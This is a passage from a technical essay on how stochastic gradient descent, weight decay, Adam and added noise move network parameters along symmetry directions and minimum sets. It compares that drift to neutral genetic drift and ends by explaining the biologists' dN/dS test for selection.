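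Linear networks have all the symmetries that the theorem requires. The researchers also trained two-layer networks with nonlinear tanh units. For these, the only exact symmetry of this kind in Zhao and colleagues' list is a reversal of signs, so the theorem does not strictly apply. After 10,000 steps, the networks trained with SGD still resembled the prediction for linear networks, but those trained on all the data at once did not. Three other types of unit, including the ReLU, gave similar results under SGD. This suggests that approximate symmetries are often enough, although the networks were small, the task was simple, and the evidence is mainly plots in which the two layers' matrices look alike.

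Movement along these paths can affect whether training works. In a simple matrix factorisation, the weights grew without limit when the learning rate was 0.008 from the start, but training worked when the rate was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps and 0.008 after that. According to Ziyin and colleagues, noise during those 5,000 steps had moved the weights to a part of the loss surface with less curvature, where larger steps are safe. In the ab model, the curvature across the curve, a² + b², also falls, from 10 at (3, 1) to 6 at the balance point. But in the linear networks, SGD moved towards flatter solutions for some data distributions and sharper ones for others.

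### Where the push is absent

The push fades as a network fits its training examples more closely. In the ab model it is proportional to r², so with residuals of 0.1 instead of 1, the 10,000 steps become a million. If the residuals are zero, the push stops and the weights stay where they are on the path. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant to large language models, because there is far more text available than the models could fit perfectly. That is reasonable for a single pass of pretraining, but less so for many epochs of fine-tuning on a small dataset. The theorem also assumes SGD. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so its steps need not be perpendicular to symmetry directions.

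Some symmetries are discrete, so they define no direction v(w) for the weights to move in. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with all their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so a layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Each swap is a single jump that can't be divided into smaller swaps.

Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, show that a symmetry of this type constrains the gradient only at settings where the two units are identical, so that swapping them changes nothing. Near such settings, SGD can still produce systematic motion. Ramachandran and Sra give conditions under which two nearly identical units will probably stay close together. If the noise is equally strong in every direction in which the units can differ, it can keep them together by itself only when there is just one such direction. With more than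 one, the gradient or weight decay must also pull them together.

Yang and Ziyin also extend the perpendicularity result to changes that alter the output in a known way. For example, multiplying every weight by c in a ReLU network with m layers and no biases multiplies its output by cᵐ. The loss changes along this direction, but its slope can be calculated from the output alone.

Rotations are the most important exception, because they provide continuous paths. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) examine a two-layer linear network with two hidden units, which has four independent symmetry directions. Two of them rescale one unit each, the third mixes the units in a symmetric way, and the fourth rotates them into each other. The network has only three independent conserved quantities, and the rotation contributes none. Nguyen and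 Montúfar prove that, in general, independent conserved quantities always come with independent symmetries, but a symmetry may not have a corresponding conserved quantity.

The reason is easiest to see with two weights, p and q. A rotation moves them in a circle, in the direction (−q, p). In the proof for rescaling, C measured position because it rises steadily along the symmetry path. No such measure exists for a rotation, because it would have to return to its starting value after a full turn, which a steadily rising quantity can't do. In the theorem's notation, the matrix A for a rotation is not symmetric, and w·Aw is zero everywhere.

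There are also many rotations. Two linear layers with 64 hidden units between them have 64 × 64 = 4,096 independent symmetry directions, if both layers are large enough. Of these, 2,080 have a symmetric matrix and the other 2,016 are rotations, so the theorem leaves out nearly half of the directions.

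## Wandering among equally good solutions

A network's weights can keep changing after its loss has stopped falling. By then they are usually at or near a minimum set, a connected set of parameter settings that all reach the lowest training loss, and SGD may keep moving them along this set for as long as training lasts. This slow movement is the best candidate for a counterpart of neutral evolution, because the network changes while its performance stays the same. Depending on the noise, though, the weights may be pushed steadily along the set, follow a random walk, do some of both, or not move at all.

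### Off the set and back

The ab model shows how the movement arises. If the targets average 3, the minimum set is the curve ab = 3. Suppose the weights are at (3, 1) and one noisy example moves them to (2.9, 0.7), as in the earlier step with η = 0.1 and a residual of 1. The output falls to 2.03, and later gradient steps bring it back towards 3. If these steps are very small, they preserve the new imbalance of 7.92, so the weights return to the curve at about (2.988, 1.004) instead of (3, 1).

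A residual of −1 would have moved the weights to the other side of the curve but left the same imbalance, so they would have come back to the curve at the same point. Residuals of opposite sign cause the same small displacement, and these displacements add up over many steps.

Minimum sets that don't come from a symmetry behave similarly. One example is a valley with a level floor, where y is the position along the floor, x is the distance from its centre line, and the loss is ½h(y)x², so h(y) is the curvature of the walls at y. The slope along the valley is zero on the centre line and ½h′(y)x² away from it, with the same sign on both sides of the line. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights slightly towards gentler walls as it brings them back to the floor. If noise keeps the average of x² at V, then y changes by about −½ηh′(y)V per step.

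### The limiting equation

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, turned this picture into a general equation. They define Φ(w) as the point on the minimum set that gradient descent from w would reach if it took infinitely small steps. Following Φ(w) instead of w filters out the fast movement across the set and leaves the slow movement along it. With time t measured as η² times the number of steps, they prove that as η shrinks to zero the position Y on the set follows

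dY = Pσ dW + ½ ∂²Φ[Σ] dt.

The matrix σ is a square root of the noise covariance Σ, and P keeps only the part of a movement that lies along the set. The term Pσ dW is therefore random wandering driven by noise that points along the set. The other term is systematic motion, calculated by multiplying each second derivative of Φ by the matching entry of Σ and adding the results.

Some of the systematic motion keeps Y on the set, since a random step in a straight line would leave a curved set. The rest comes from noise across the set, as in the valley, and from any correlation between that noise and the noise along the set.

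Both terms need about 1/η² steps to move the weights a noticeable distance. Random movements of size η add up to η√T after T steps, while systematic motion of size η² per step adds up to η²T. Both reach 1 when T = 1/η², which is 10,000 steps for η = 0.01. An earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move by about η^0.4, which approaches zero as η does.

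The theorem holds in the limit of small learning rates, for plain SGD on a smooth set of minima with the same number of curved directions at every point. It does not cover momentum or Adam.

If a network fits every training example exactly, Σ is zero on the set and both terms disappear, so ordinary minibatch training stops wherever it first reaches the set.

At the other extreme, the noise is equally strong in all directions, like that of blind mutation. Li and colleagues show that Y then takes a random walk along the set but is also pushed towards places where the product of the non-zero curvatures is small. So even blind noise doesn't make all parts of the valley floor equally likely. In the long run, a stretch with four times the curvature is occupied half as often. This is compatible with Whitelam and colleagues' result that settings with equal loss are equally probable under mutation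 and selection, because a less curved stretch is wider and contains more settings with a low loss.

### Label noise removes the randomness

Engineers sometimes add label noise by randomly changing the correct answers during training. Suppose a network fits its data exactly, and they raise or lower each example's answer by δ at random every time the example comes up. The example's gradient is then ±δ times the slope of the network's output. Moving along the minimum set doesn't change the output for any training example, so this gradient has no component along the set and the random term in the equation is zero.

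The noise across the set remains, and its covariance is proportional to the curvature matrix, with a factor c = δ². In the valley, steeper walls pull x back harder, but label noise also kicks it harder there. The two effects cancel, leaving V = ηc/2 whatever the curvature, so y moves by −η²ch′(y)/4 per step. Li and colleagues' general result has the same form:

dY/dt = −(c/4) × P∇(sum of the curvatures).

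Although the noise is random, the path in the limit is deterministic and moves steadily towards flatter solutions. The ab model with randomly varying targets is an example of label noise. For η = 0.01, this equation predicts that its imbalance falls from 8 to 2.9 in 10,000 steps, compared with 2.8 in the earlier calculation for finite steps.

Li and colleagues apply their equation to a linear model whose weights are each a difference of two squares, u² − v², when only κ of the d correct weights differ from zero. The sum of the curvatures is then roughly four times the total of u² + v². For a given weight, u² + v² is smallest when either u or v is zero, and it then equals the weight's absolute value. Training reduces the sum of the curvatures, so it moves towards the solution with the smallest total of absolute weights. With random inputs, about κ ln d examples are enough to recover the correct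 weights from almost any starting point. But when gradient descent starts from very large values, with 1,000 examples and 10,000 weights, its error is at least 90 per cent of the error of a model that always predicts zero.

*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers a nonlinear case, a network with one hidden layer and fixed outgoing weights. It assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent and that the units have a suitable response curve, such as x³ + x. From any start, label-noise SGD with a small enough learning rate η reaches the flattest zero-loss solution in about 1/η² steps. All the hidden units then respond identically to each training example. If there are ten units and the target is 5, each contributes 0.5. Every run ends with the same responses, whatever the starting weights.

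Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, tested the effect on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, using the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They first produced two networks that classified all the training images correctly but did poorly on new ones. One was trained by gradient descent on all the data and scored 76 per cent on the test images. The other was fitted to random labels before the true ones and scored 48 per cent. They then continued training both networks with label noise, flipping labels with probability 0.2. Both moved to flatter solutions. The first became as accurate as a network trained by ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1 percentage point of that accuracy.

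Damian and colleagues say that ordinary minibatch SGD would not have moved from either starting point. That is exactly true for squared error at zero loss, but the experiment used cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero, so SGD would still have moved somewhat. The close relation between flatness and test accuracy is good evidence for the push toward flatter solutions, though it comes from three random seeds per setting.

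Ordinary training noise is not exactly proportional to curvature, so systematic motion may never settle at a particular solution. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. But in the measurements that Kühn and Rosenow cite, noise and curvature matched fairly well in real networks. To that extent, the label-noise result is a better guide to ordinary training than a random walk.

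### A network that takes a random walk

The opposite case comes from research on representational drift, the gradual change in how a brain responds to a familiar stimulus. In the brain area that processes smells, this drift is slower for smells the animal encounters often. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) asked whether the noise of SGD alone could produce such changes.

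The network has two linear layers, with n inputs, at least n hidden units, and n outputs. It learns to reproduce its input from an endless stream of random stimuli, one per step, so the noise doesn't cancel as it can over shuffled epochs. The loss for each stimulus is half the squared error plus a weight decay term, γ/2 times the sum of all squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero.

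Weight decay penalizes unequal layers, which removes the rescaling symmetries and leaves only rotations of the hidden units. It also keeps the output slightly too small, by a fraction γ/s for a stimulus direction in which the data have variance s. Stimuli therefore keep producing gradients after training has converged. Without weight decay, the network would fit perfectly and the noise would vanish.

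Every point on the minimum set is a rotated copy of every other, so no part is flatter than the rest and nothing pushes the network in a particular direction. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov find that the representation of a stimulus (its pattern of hidden activity) takes a random walk over a sphere. If the stimuli vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, half the mean squared angle per step is

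D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ).

They checked their formulas by simulating more than 10,000 copies of a network that started from the same weights but saw different random stimuli, and the results agreed closely with the theory. The walk can be very slow. With n = 10, γ = 0.04 and η = 0.005, values they used in their simulations, a representation takes about 220 billion steps to turn by a typical angle of one radian (57 degrees). With n = 3 and η = γ = 0.1, it takes about 7 million.

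They then showed the network one particular stimulus with probability α and random ones otherwise. At α = 0.5 and for large n, their formulas imply that the frequent stimulus drifts at 46 per cent of the rate of the others, in line with the experiments on smell. But both rates are higher than they would be if every stimulus were random, by a factor of about 3.7 for the frequent stimulus and 8 for the others. Repeating one stimulus makes the others rarer, and weight decay then leaves larger errors on them.

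The random walk also leaves out many of the available directions. With 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the minimum set has 145 independent directions at each point. In 45 of them, the representations rotate within the 10-dimensional space they already occupy, and in the other 100 they turn towards unused dimensions of the hidden layer. SGD moves the network along only the first 45, whereas noise added equally to every weight would move it along all 145.

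### How steps without rotation add up to a turn

SGD can rotate the hidden units even though the gradient of every example is perpendicular to the rotation. In a layer with two hidden units, each input has one weight to each unit, and we can draw this pair of weights as an arrow in a plane. The outgoing weights form arrows in the same way, and rotating the units turns all the arrows through the same angle. A small step is perpendicular to this rotation only if the angles through which it turns the arrows, each multiplied by the arrow's squared length, add up to zero.

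Suppose there are just two arrows, A and B, both of length 1, and the following changes take place:

1. A turns 10° clockwise and B turns 10° anticlockwise.
2. A doubles in length.
3. The arrows close the extra 20° between them. A now has a squared length of 4, so it turns back only 4° while B turns back 16°.
4. A shrinks to its original length.

The arrows end with their original lengths and the original angle between them, but both now point 6° clockwise of where they started, even though no stage contains any overall rotation in the sense just defined. Going round the loop in the opposite order would turn them 6° anticlockwise. A falling cat uses the same effect to land on its feet without any overall spin.

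In training, noise changes the lengths and angles and the gradient restores them, so the weights keep going round small loops of this kind in random order. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's derivation agrees with this account, though it doesn't use loops. They find that the part of each gradient that lies along the minimum set is zero on the set and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Off the set, this part is nonzero because the gradient is perpendicular to the direction of rotation at the weights' actual position, and that direction differs slightly from the one at the nearest point of the set.

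The loops also explain the powers in the formula for D. The squared distance from the set is typically about ηγ². For small loops, the net turn is proportional to the change in length times the change in angle, so it is also about ηγ². The weights start a new independent loop roughly every 1/η steps. In a random walk the squared turns add up, which gives (ηγ²)² × η, or η³γ⁴, per step.

The same loops cannot move a network along a rescaling symmetry. The imbalance between the weights is conserved, so when the output returns to its old value, the weights do too. Rotations have no conserved quantity that would force this return.

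This random walk is too slow to appear in Li and colleagues' equation, which describes the limit as the learning rate η goes to zero. After 1/η² steps, the mean squared angle is proportional to η, so it vanishes in that limit. A substantial turn takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η³, so a learning rate ten times smaller requires a thousand times as many steps.

### Stimuli the network has learned to ignore

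Noise can also come from data irrelevant to the task. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, compared four kinds of network. Two learn by Hebbian rules, which change a connection according to the activity at its two ends. One of these uses Oja's rule, and the other is a Similarity Matching network, which also has connections among its outputs. The remaining two learn by SGD. One is an autoencoder, which reproduces its input through a narrow hidden layer, and the other learns to match given answers.

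In a simplified dataset, the inputs have variance 1 in the m directions that the network represents and a small variance λ in the n − m directions that it ignores. For Oja's rule and Similarity Matching, the diffusion rate is then about

D = η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8.

The autoencoder's rate is a quarter of this, where m is the size of its hidden layer. Doubling the variance of the irrelevant stimuli makes the representations of the relevant ones drift four times as fast. In the network trained on given answers, weight decay causes some drift even without irrelevant stimuli, and they add to it.

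Oja's rule shows why ignored stimuli have this effect. After convergence, its update is proportional to the product of the relevant and irrelevant parts of the input, so only an input with both parts pushes the weights off the minimum set. The resulting errors contribute to the random walk. In all four networks, when the weights are on the set, the noise has no component along it, which is why D contains η³. Pashakhanloo notes that the rate would be proportional to η² if the noise had such a component.

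The formula also predicts that drift rises and then falls as the network represents more directions, because representing more directions gives the network more room to rotate but leaves fewer stimuli to ignore. Pashakhanloo found this pattern with images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 numbers each. The drift disappeared when the network represented all 20 directions.

A nonlinear network behaved similarly. It learned to report a position on a ring from eight inputs, six of which were noise, and each of its ten hidden units came to respond to a particular stretch of the ring. Between 1.25 million and 5 million steps, the units' preferred positions changed, while the similarities between the responses to different positions stayed the same. Stronger noise in the six irrelevant inputs sped up the change. This result comes from a simulation of a small network, and the formulas apply to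 linear networks. Larger models contain some exact rotational symmetries, for example between the value and output matrices in a transformer's attention layers, because there is no nonlinear step between those matrices.

### How close this comes to genetic drift

The rotating networks share the central feature of genetic drift. Chance changes accumulate uncorrected, so copies that start out identical diverge while performing equally well.

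The rate at which a representation diffuses depends on the learning rate, the curvature around the set of minima, and how much the data vary in each direction. None of these corresponds to population size, which is the same for all neutral variants. One could choose an "effective population size" to match the spread of any one representation, but it would be wrong for others, and it would change if the network began to see some stimulus more often.

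The speed of drift also depends on the learning rule. Suppose two of the represented directions have variance 4 and another two have variance 1, with much weaker irrelevant stimuli. By Pashakhanloo's formulas, the two high-variance representations rotate into each other four times as fast as the low-variance pair under Oja's rule, but one-sixteenth as fast under Similarity Matching. Both networks extract the same information from the data. So even if we know that a change is neutral for the task, we can't tell from that alone which of two representations should change faster.

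Pashakhanloo also considers a network whose connections receive random noise of variance ησ² at every step. This noise adds ησ²(m − 1)/4 to the diffusion rate of each representation, equally in all directions and independently of the data, so it is much closer to a common neutral rate. A small amount is enough to dominate. For Oja's rule with η = 0.01 and two ignored directions, σ only has to exceed 0.01λ. But σ, like the mutation rate in Grimmer's model, is an extra setting that ordinary SGD lacks.

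Researchers can also impose a random walk. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) moves small linear networks at random along their solution sets for 100 steps and tests whether a decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity still works later. Such a walk shows what unbiased wandering would look like, but not whether training produces it.

Comparing finished models would not reveal the wandering of rotations either. Suppose the starting weights of a linear network come from the usual Gaussian distribution, with the same spread for all hidden units. All orientations of the hidden layer are then equally likely at the start, and they stay equally likely throughout training because SGD treats every orientation alike. Runs with different seeds would therefore show the same spread of orientations whether or not the networks had wandered. Detecting the random walk requires following the same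 network over time or starting several copies from the same weights.

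## What weight decay, adaptive step sizes and added noise do to unused parameters

Most of the results so far are for plain SGD, but engineers usually train large networks with weight decay and an optimiser such as Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. Both change what happens to parameters that the network doesn't use.

### Weight decay without a gradient

At every step, weight decay multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With η = 0.0003, a weight that receives no gradient loses 0.003 per cent of its value per step. After 100,000 steps, the fraction that remains is

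(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05.

If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero over the run, about 22 per cent remains.

In the linear regression example with inputs (1, 2), the weights from two runs stayed (2, −1) apart however long training lasted. Weight decay shrinks this difference by the same factor at every step, so both runs end near (1, 2), the shortest of the many weight vectors that fit the example equally well.

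Weight decay does not shrink every unused parameter. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, follow a common practice of switching decay off for embedding tables and a few other small sets of parameters, which leaves an unread embedding row at its starting values. In a purely bfloat16 system, a change of 0.003 per cent is lost to rounding. The effect of a given λ also depends on the implementation. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, point out that the original proposal multiplies weights by 1 − λ, whereas the widely used PyTorch software uses 1 − ηλ. With λ = 0.1, the original version would almost erase an unused weight in 50 steps.

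An unused gene loses its original content at an exponential rate too. If each letter mutates with probability u per generation, about e^(−ut) of the letters are still unchanged after t generations. But mutation replaces the lost letters with others, so copies of the gene in isolated populations come to differ from each other as well as from their ancestor. Weight decay shrinks an unused weight towards zero in every run, which makes runs with different starting weights more alike. Some mutations delete DNA and shorten a gene, but chance determines which pieces a lineage loses.

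### How Adam enlarges small noise

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and q, the average of their squares. Its step is

new w = w − ηm / (√q + ε).

With the standard settings, m covers roughly the last 10 gradients and q the last 1,000. The constant ε, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. AdamW applies weight decay as a separate term, without dividing it by √q.

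Suppose a parameter's gradient is pure noise with an average of zero. If the noise were a thousand times weaker, m and √q would both be a thousand times smaller, and the step would be the same. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) add up what a single gradient g contributes to the current step and, through m, to later ones. The total is about ηg/√q, and its average square is η² however weak the noise is. After T independent gradients, the parameter is therefore typically about η√T from its starting point.

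With a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam moves an unused parameter by 0.03 over 10,000 steps, whether the gradient noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.00001. SGD with the same learning rate would move it by 0.0003 in the first case and 0.0000003 in the second. Batch size doesn't affect the distance under Adam either, because larger batches weaken the noise and Adam scales it back up.

If a parameter's gradient is always exactly zero, m is zero and Adam doesn't move it. A parameter with no gradient therefore behaves very differently from one with a tiny, useless gradient. Parameters that rarely get a gradient fall in between. By the same reasoning, an embedding row whose token appears once in 1,000 steps moves about 80 per cent as far as one whose token appears at every step, and a row whose token appears once in 100,000 steps moves about a tenth as far.

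Adam makes the steps of different parameters similar in size, but it doesn't make them independent. Two weights whose gradients are always in the ratio 1 to 2 still move together under Adam, but by equal amounts. In the regression example, Adam therefore goes from (0, 0) to (1.67, 1.67), whereas SGD would reach (1, 2). Part of Adam's movement is along (2, −1), a direction in which no example gives a gradient.

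An older way of using weight decay with Adam adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that parameters with large gradients decay less as a result. An unused parameter decays much more because its only gradient is the penalty's, λw. Adam divides that gradient by its recent size, so the first steps have length η for almost any λ. A weight that starts at 0.02 gets close to zero within a few hundred steps, compared with roughly 100,000 under AdamW.

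### The balance between noise and decay

Now suppose AdamW trains a parameter that receives noise but no average gradient. If V is the variance of its value across runs, each step of decay multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)² and the noise adds η²:

new V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η².

V stops changing when

V = η² / (2ηλ − η²λ²) ≈ η / (2λ).

For η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this variance is 0.0015, which gives a typical spread of about 0.04. Many networks start with weights of about 0.02, so noise alone would nearly double the typical size of such a weight. A weight with no gradient at all would shrink to 0.001 over 100,000 steps, although both weights are equally useless to the network. The variance V covers 86 per cent of the distance to its final value in about 1/(ηλ), or 33,000, steps.

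The derivation assumes that the gradient is almost entirely noise, and that this noise has constant strength, is independent from step to step, and doesn't depend on the weight's value. It also assumes that η and λ are constant and that √q is much larger than ε.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi first published this analysis in 2023, treating all the weights that feed into a unit as one vector. In the state they call rotational equilibrium, the length of a vector of C weights settles at √(ηC/2λ), while its direction keeps changing. The average angle it turns per step depends on the product ηλ and the momentum setting, but not on the size of the gradients. With the values above and the usual momentum of 0.9, the vector turns about a tenth of a degree per step. After 33,000 steps it typically points 68 degrees away from its earlier direction.

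This is the closest thing in ordinary training to a neutral rate that we can calculate in advance. But Kimura's u is a property of the organism that biologists have to measure, whereas an engineer chooses η and λ. Doubling λ halves the variance of every noise-driven weight.

### How well the random walk describes trained networks

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi's formulas matched a simulated layer with random inputs and random gradients. They also matched an image-recognition network, ResNet-20, after an initial phase. ResNet-20 was trained on the same images many times, which could have made the noise cancel over each epoch, as it does when the weights barely move. Presumably the gradients for each image changed too much between epochs for the noise to cancel. In a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, the gradients consistently offset a little of the decay, but the formulas'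 predictions were still reasonable.

More recently, Fan and colleagues measured the balance in larger models. They trained LLaMA-type language models and measured the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Doubling λ reduced these values by a factor of about √2, as the formula predicts. They also ran AdamW on a small network with random inputs and random gradients, so that there was nothing to learn. The size of its weights settled roughly in proportion to √(η/λ). Its largest singular values grew with the network's width in the same way as in the language models, so this pattern in a trained model is not by itself evidence of learning.

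Ding (2026) interprets the growth of the weights differently in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*. Ding trained a language model with 70 million parameters and split the change in its squared weights into contributions from decay, the squared length of each step, and alignment, which is the tendency of a step to point in the same direction as the weights. Alignment, which Ding interprets as the learning signal, made up 88 to 94 per cent of the total during the first 5,000 steps.

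Because of momentum, purely random gradients would give nearly the same figure. Each Adam step partly repeats the steps just before it, which are already in the weights, so steps align with the weights even when the gradients are random. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, derives the size of this effect. At Ding's momentum setting of 0.9, alignment would account for about 95 per cent of the growth if the gradients were only noise. Leaving decay aside, Ding's measurements also give about 95 per cent at every listed point in the first 10,000 steps.

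One can also apply the equation for V to this run, using Ding's settings (λ = 0.01, and a learning rate that falls from 0.001 to a tenth of that) and starting from the measured weight size at step 250. The results are typical weight sizes:

| Step | Calculated from noise alone | Measured by Ding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| 2,500 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
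| 20,000 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

The calculation is about a fifth too high at first, but within 3 per cent from step 5,000. Some of that agreement could be luck, since this is a single small model and errors can cancel. The model did learn, so its gradients can't have been pure noise, but as with evolution strategies, useful movement can be a small share of the squared distance. The growth of the weights is poor evidence of a learning signal, because noise would have made them grow about as much.

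Momentum also helps settle a disagreement about why the weights grow in length. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi attribute the growth to movement at right angles to the weights. Chou trained an image-recognition model while cancelling, at every step, the growth from the perpendicular part of the step. The length of the weights barely changed, and accuracy was 77.15 per cent instead of 77.45. Chou concludes that the perpendicular part matters little, and derives the balance from the independence of updates and weights alone. But in a random walk with momentum, the perpendicular part of each single step contributes only about 5 per cent of the growth, so Chou's result is what we should expect from the random-walk account. In that account, a gradient's total contribution over many steps, rather than each single step, is perpendicular to the weights on average.

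### Average gradients too weak to matter

With AdamW, the noise can permanently hide a weak average gradient. Suppose the average gradient is g and the noise in a batch has a much larger standard deviation s. Adam's average step then has length ηg/s, and decay pulls the weight back by ηλw, so the weight settles at an average distance of g/(sλ) from zero. This is larger than the random spread √(η/2λ) only if

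g/s > √(ηλ/2).

For the values above, the right-hand side is about 0.004. Under SGD without weight decay, even a weaker gradient would eventually outweigh the noise. Under AdamW, training longer does not help once the balance is reached, because weight decay erases the effects of old steps as fast as new steps add their own.

This makes the cut-off more like the one for nearly neutral mutations, which also doesn't depend on how long one waits. Batch size takes the place of population size. Making the batch four times as large halves s, so a gradient half as strong can stand out from the noise, whereas in a population four times as large, selection can act on effects a quarter as strong.

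### Adam and symmetry directions

Adam's steps, unlike SGD's, need not be perpendicular to symmetry directions. In the batch normalisation example, the weights were (3, 4) and the gradient was (0.8, −0.6). If the gradient's two components have recently had sizes 0.8 and 0.6, Adam without momentum divides by those sizes and steps in the direction (−1, 1). With η = 0.1, the weights become (2.9, 4.1) and their squared length rises from 25 to 25.22. A gradient of the opposite sign would take the weights to (3.1, 3.9) and reduce the squared length to 24.82. SGD would increase it to 25.01 in both cases.

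Under Adam, noise can therefore move the weights either way along a symmetry direction, which it cannot do under SGD. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows that a weighted sum of the squared weights still behaves as the squared length does under SGD. If we multiply each squared weight by the recent size of its gradient before adding, the total rises from 16.8 to 16.814 whichever sign the gradient has. While the recent gradient sizes stay constant, the length of the weights therefore depends mostly on their direction, and it returns to nearly its old value if the direction does. But the gradient sizes change during training, and then no fixed sum behaves this way.

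The biases before a softmax are another example, because SGD without weight decay never changes their sum. Suppose three biases have gradients of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, and their recent gradients have had the same sizes. Adam lowers the first bias by η and raises the other two by η, so the sum increases by η even though it doesn't affect the network's output.

According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), training of the most advanced models is now shifting from AdamW to an optimiser called Muon, whose updates are not perpendicular to the weights either. Muon takes the averaged gradient of a whole weight matrix and makes its singular values roughly equal, which can move a weight whose own gradient is always zero. If the averaged gradient for a two-by-two matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the idealised Muon update is proportional to (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45). The bottom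 right weight moves because of the other weights' gradients.

### Noise added on purpose

Some training methods add random numbers to every parameter. Langevin sampling, a method from physics and statistics, changes each step to

new w = w − η∇L(w) + √(2η/β) × ξ,

where ξ is a list of independent random numbers with variance 1. When η is small, the probability of a parameter setting in the long run is proportional to e^(−βL), the same distribution that Whitelam and colleagues found for mutation and selection. Statisticians use the method to produce many plausible models in place of one, so that the differences between them show how uncertain the predictions are.

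An unused parameter then takes a random walk with a variance of 2ηT/β after T steps. The loss usually includes a penalty (λ/2)w², which represents the statistician's prior for the weights and keeps the parameter from drifting indefinitely. With this penalty, the variance settles at 1/(βλ), which equals the prior variance because the data provide no information about the parameter. Unlike the spread under AdamW, this variance does not depend on the learning rate.

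Differentially private training adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single training example from the finished model. At each step, the software shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a set limit, adds up the gradients, adds random noise to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by the batch size. The noise has to reach unused parameters too. If the embedding row for a rare surname still had its starting values after training, anyone who knew those values could conclude that the name never occurred in the training text.

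With a length limit of 1, noise of standard deviation 1, batches of 1,000 and η = 0.1, every parameter receives a random step of about 0.0001. After 10,000 steps without weight decay, an unused parameter is typically 0.01 from where it started. An engineer can calculate this distance before training. The noise is equally strong in every direction, as in blind mutation, but the engineer chooses its strength to meet a privacy target, and without noise the unread row would not move.

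## Why the biologist's test for selection does not carry over to a network

An engineer who adds noise to training can calculate how far the noise will move an unused parameter. Biologists don't set the mutation rate of a wild population, and often know it only roughly, but they have a test for selection that doesn't require knowing the rate. The test compares two kinds of site in the same gene, one of which shows how fast the gene would have changed without selection on its protein. A similar test for a trained network would need a substitute for those neutral sites.

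### How dN/dS works

A gene encodes a protein in three-letter words called codons. Each codon stands for one of 20 amino acids, the protein's building blocks, or marks the end of the protein. DNA has four letters, so there are 64 codons, and most amino acids have more than one. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all stand for glycine, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them doesn't change the protein. Biologists call such a mutation synonymous. A mutation from GGA to GAA, which replaces glycine with glutamic acid, is nonsynonymous.

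dN is the number of nonsynonymous substitutions per nonsynonymous site, and dS is the number of synonymous substitutions per synonymous site. The test uses rates per site because, as *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* notes, random mutations produce more nonsynonymous changes than synonymous ones. *Visualizing the GPCR Network* describes a common way to count the sites, devised by Nei and Gojobori. The last letter of GGA counts as one synonymous site because all three possible changes to it are synonymous. The last letter of TTT counts as a third of a synonymous site and two thirds of a nonsynonymous one because only the change to TTC preserves the amino acid.

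Suppose a gene in two species shows 30 changes at 300 nonsynonymous sites and 20 changes at 100 synonymous sites. Then dN is 0.1, dS is 0.2, and the ratio is 0.5. Protein-altering changes therefore spread half as easily as synonymous ones, even though there are more of them. The last step is to correct for sites that changed more than once, since a comparison of two sequences shows at most one difference per site. The simplest correction, which treats all changes of letter as equally likely, raises dN to 0.107 and dS to 0.233, so the ratio falls to 0.46.

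If synonymous mutations are neutral, the ratio estimates ω, the average chance that a protein-altering mutation becomes fixed, divided by the chance for a neutral one. Kimura showed that neutral mutations become fixed at the rate u at which they arise. Two species that separated T generations ago will therefore differ by about 2uT substitutions per synonymous site, because both lineages have been changing. At nonsynonymous sites the figure is about 2uTω. Dividing the second figure by the first leaves ω, so biologists don't need to know the mutation rate or the time since the species separated.

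A ratio below 1 indicates that selection has removed some protein-altering mutations, and a ratio above 1 indicates that it has helped some to spread. If changes to the protein made no difference, we would expect a ratio close to 1. Each of these results can have more than one explanation. In the example, the ratio of 0.5 could mean that half of the protein-altering mutations are neutral and the other half are too harmful ever to become fixed, or that all of them are slightly harmful, with 2Ns = −1.26, or s = −0.0013 in a population of 500.

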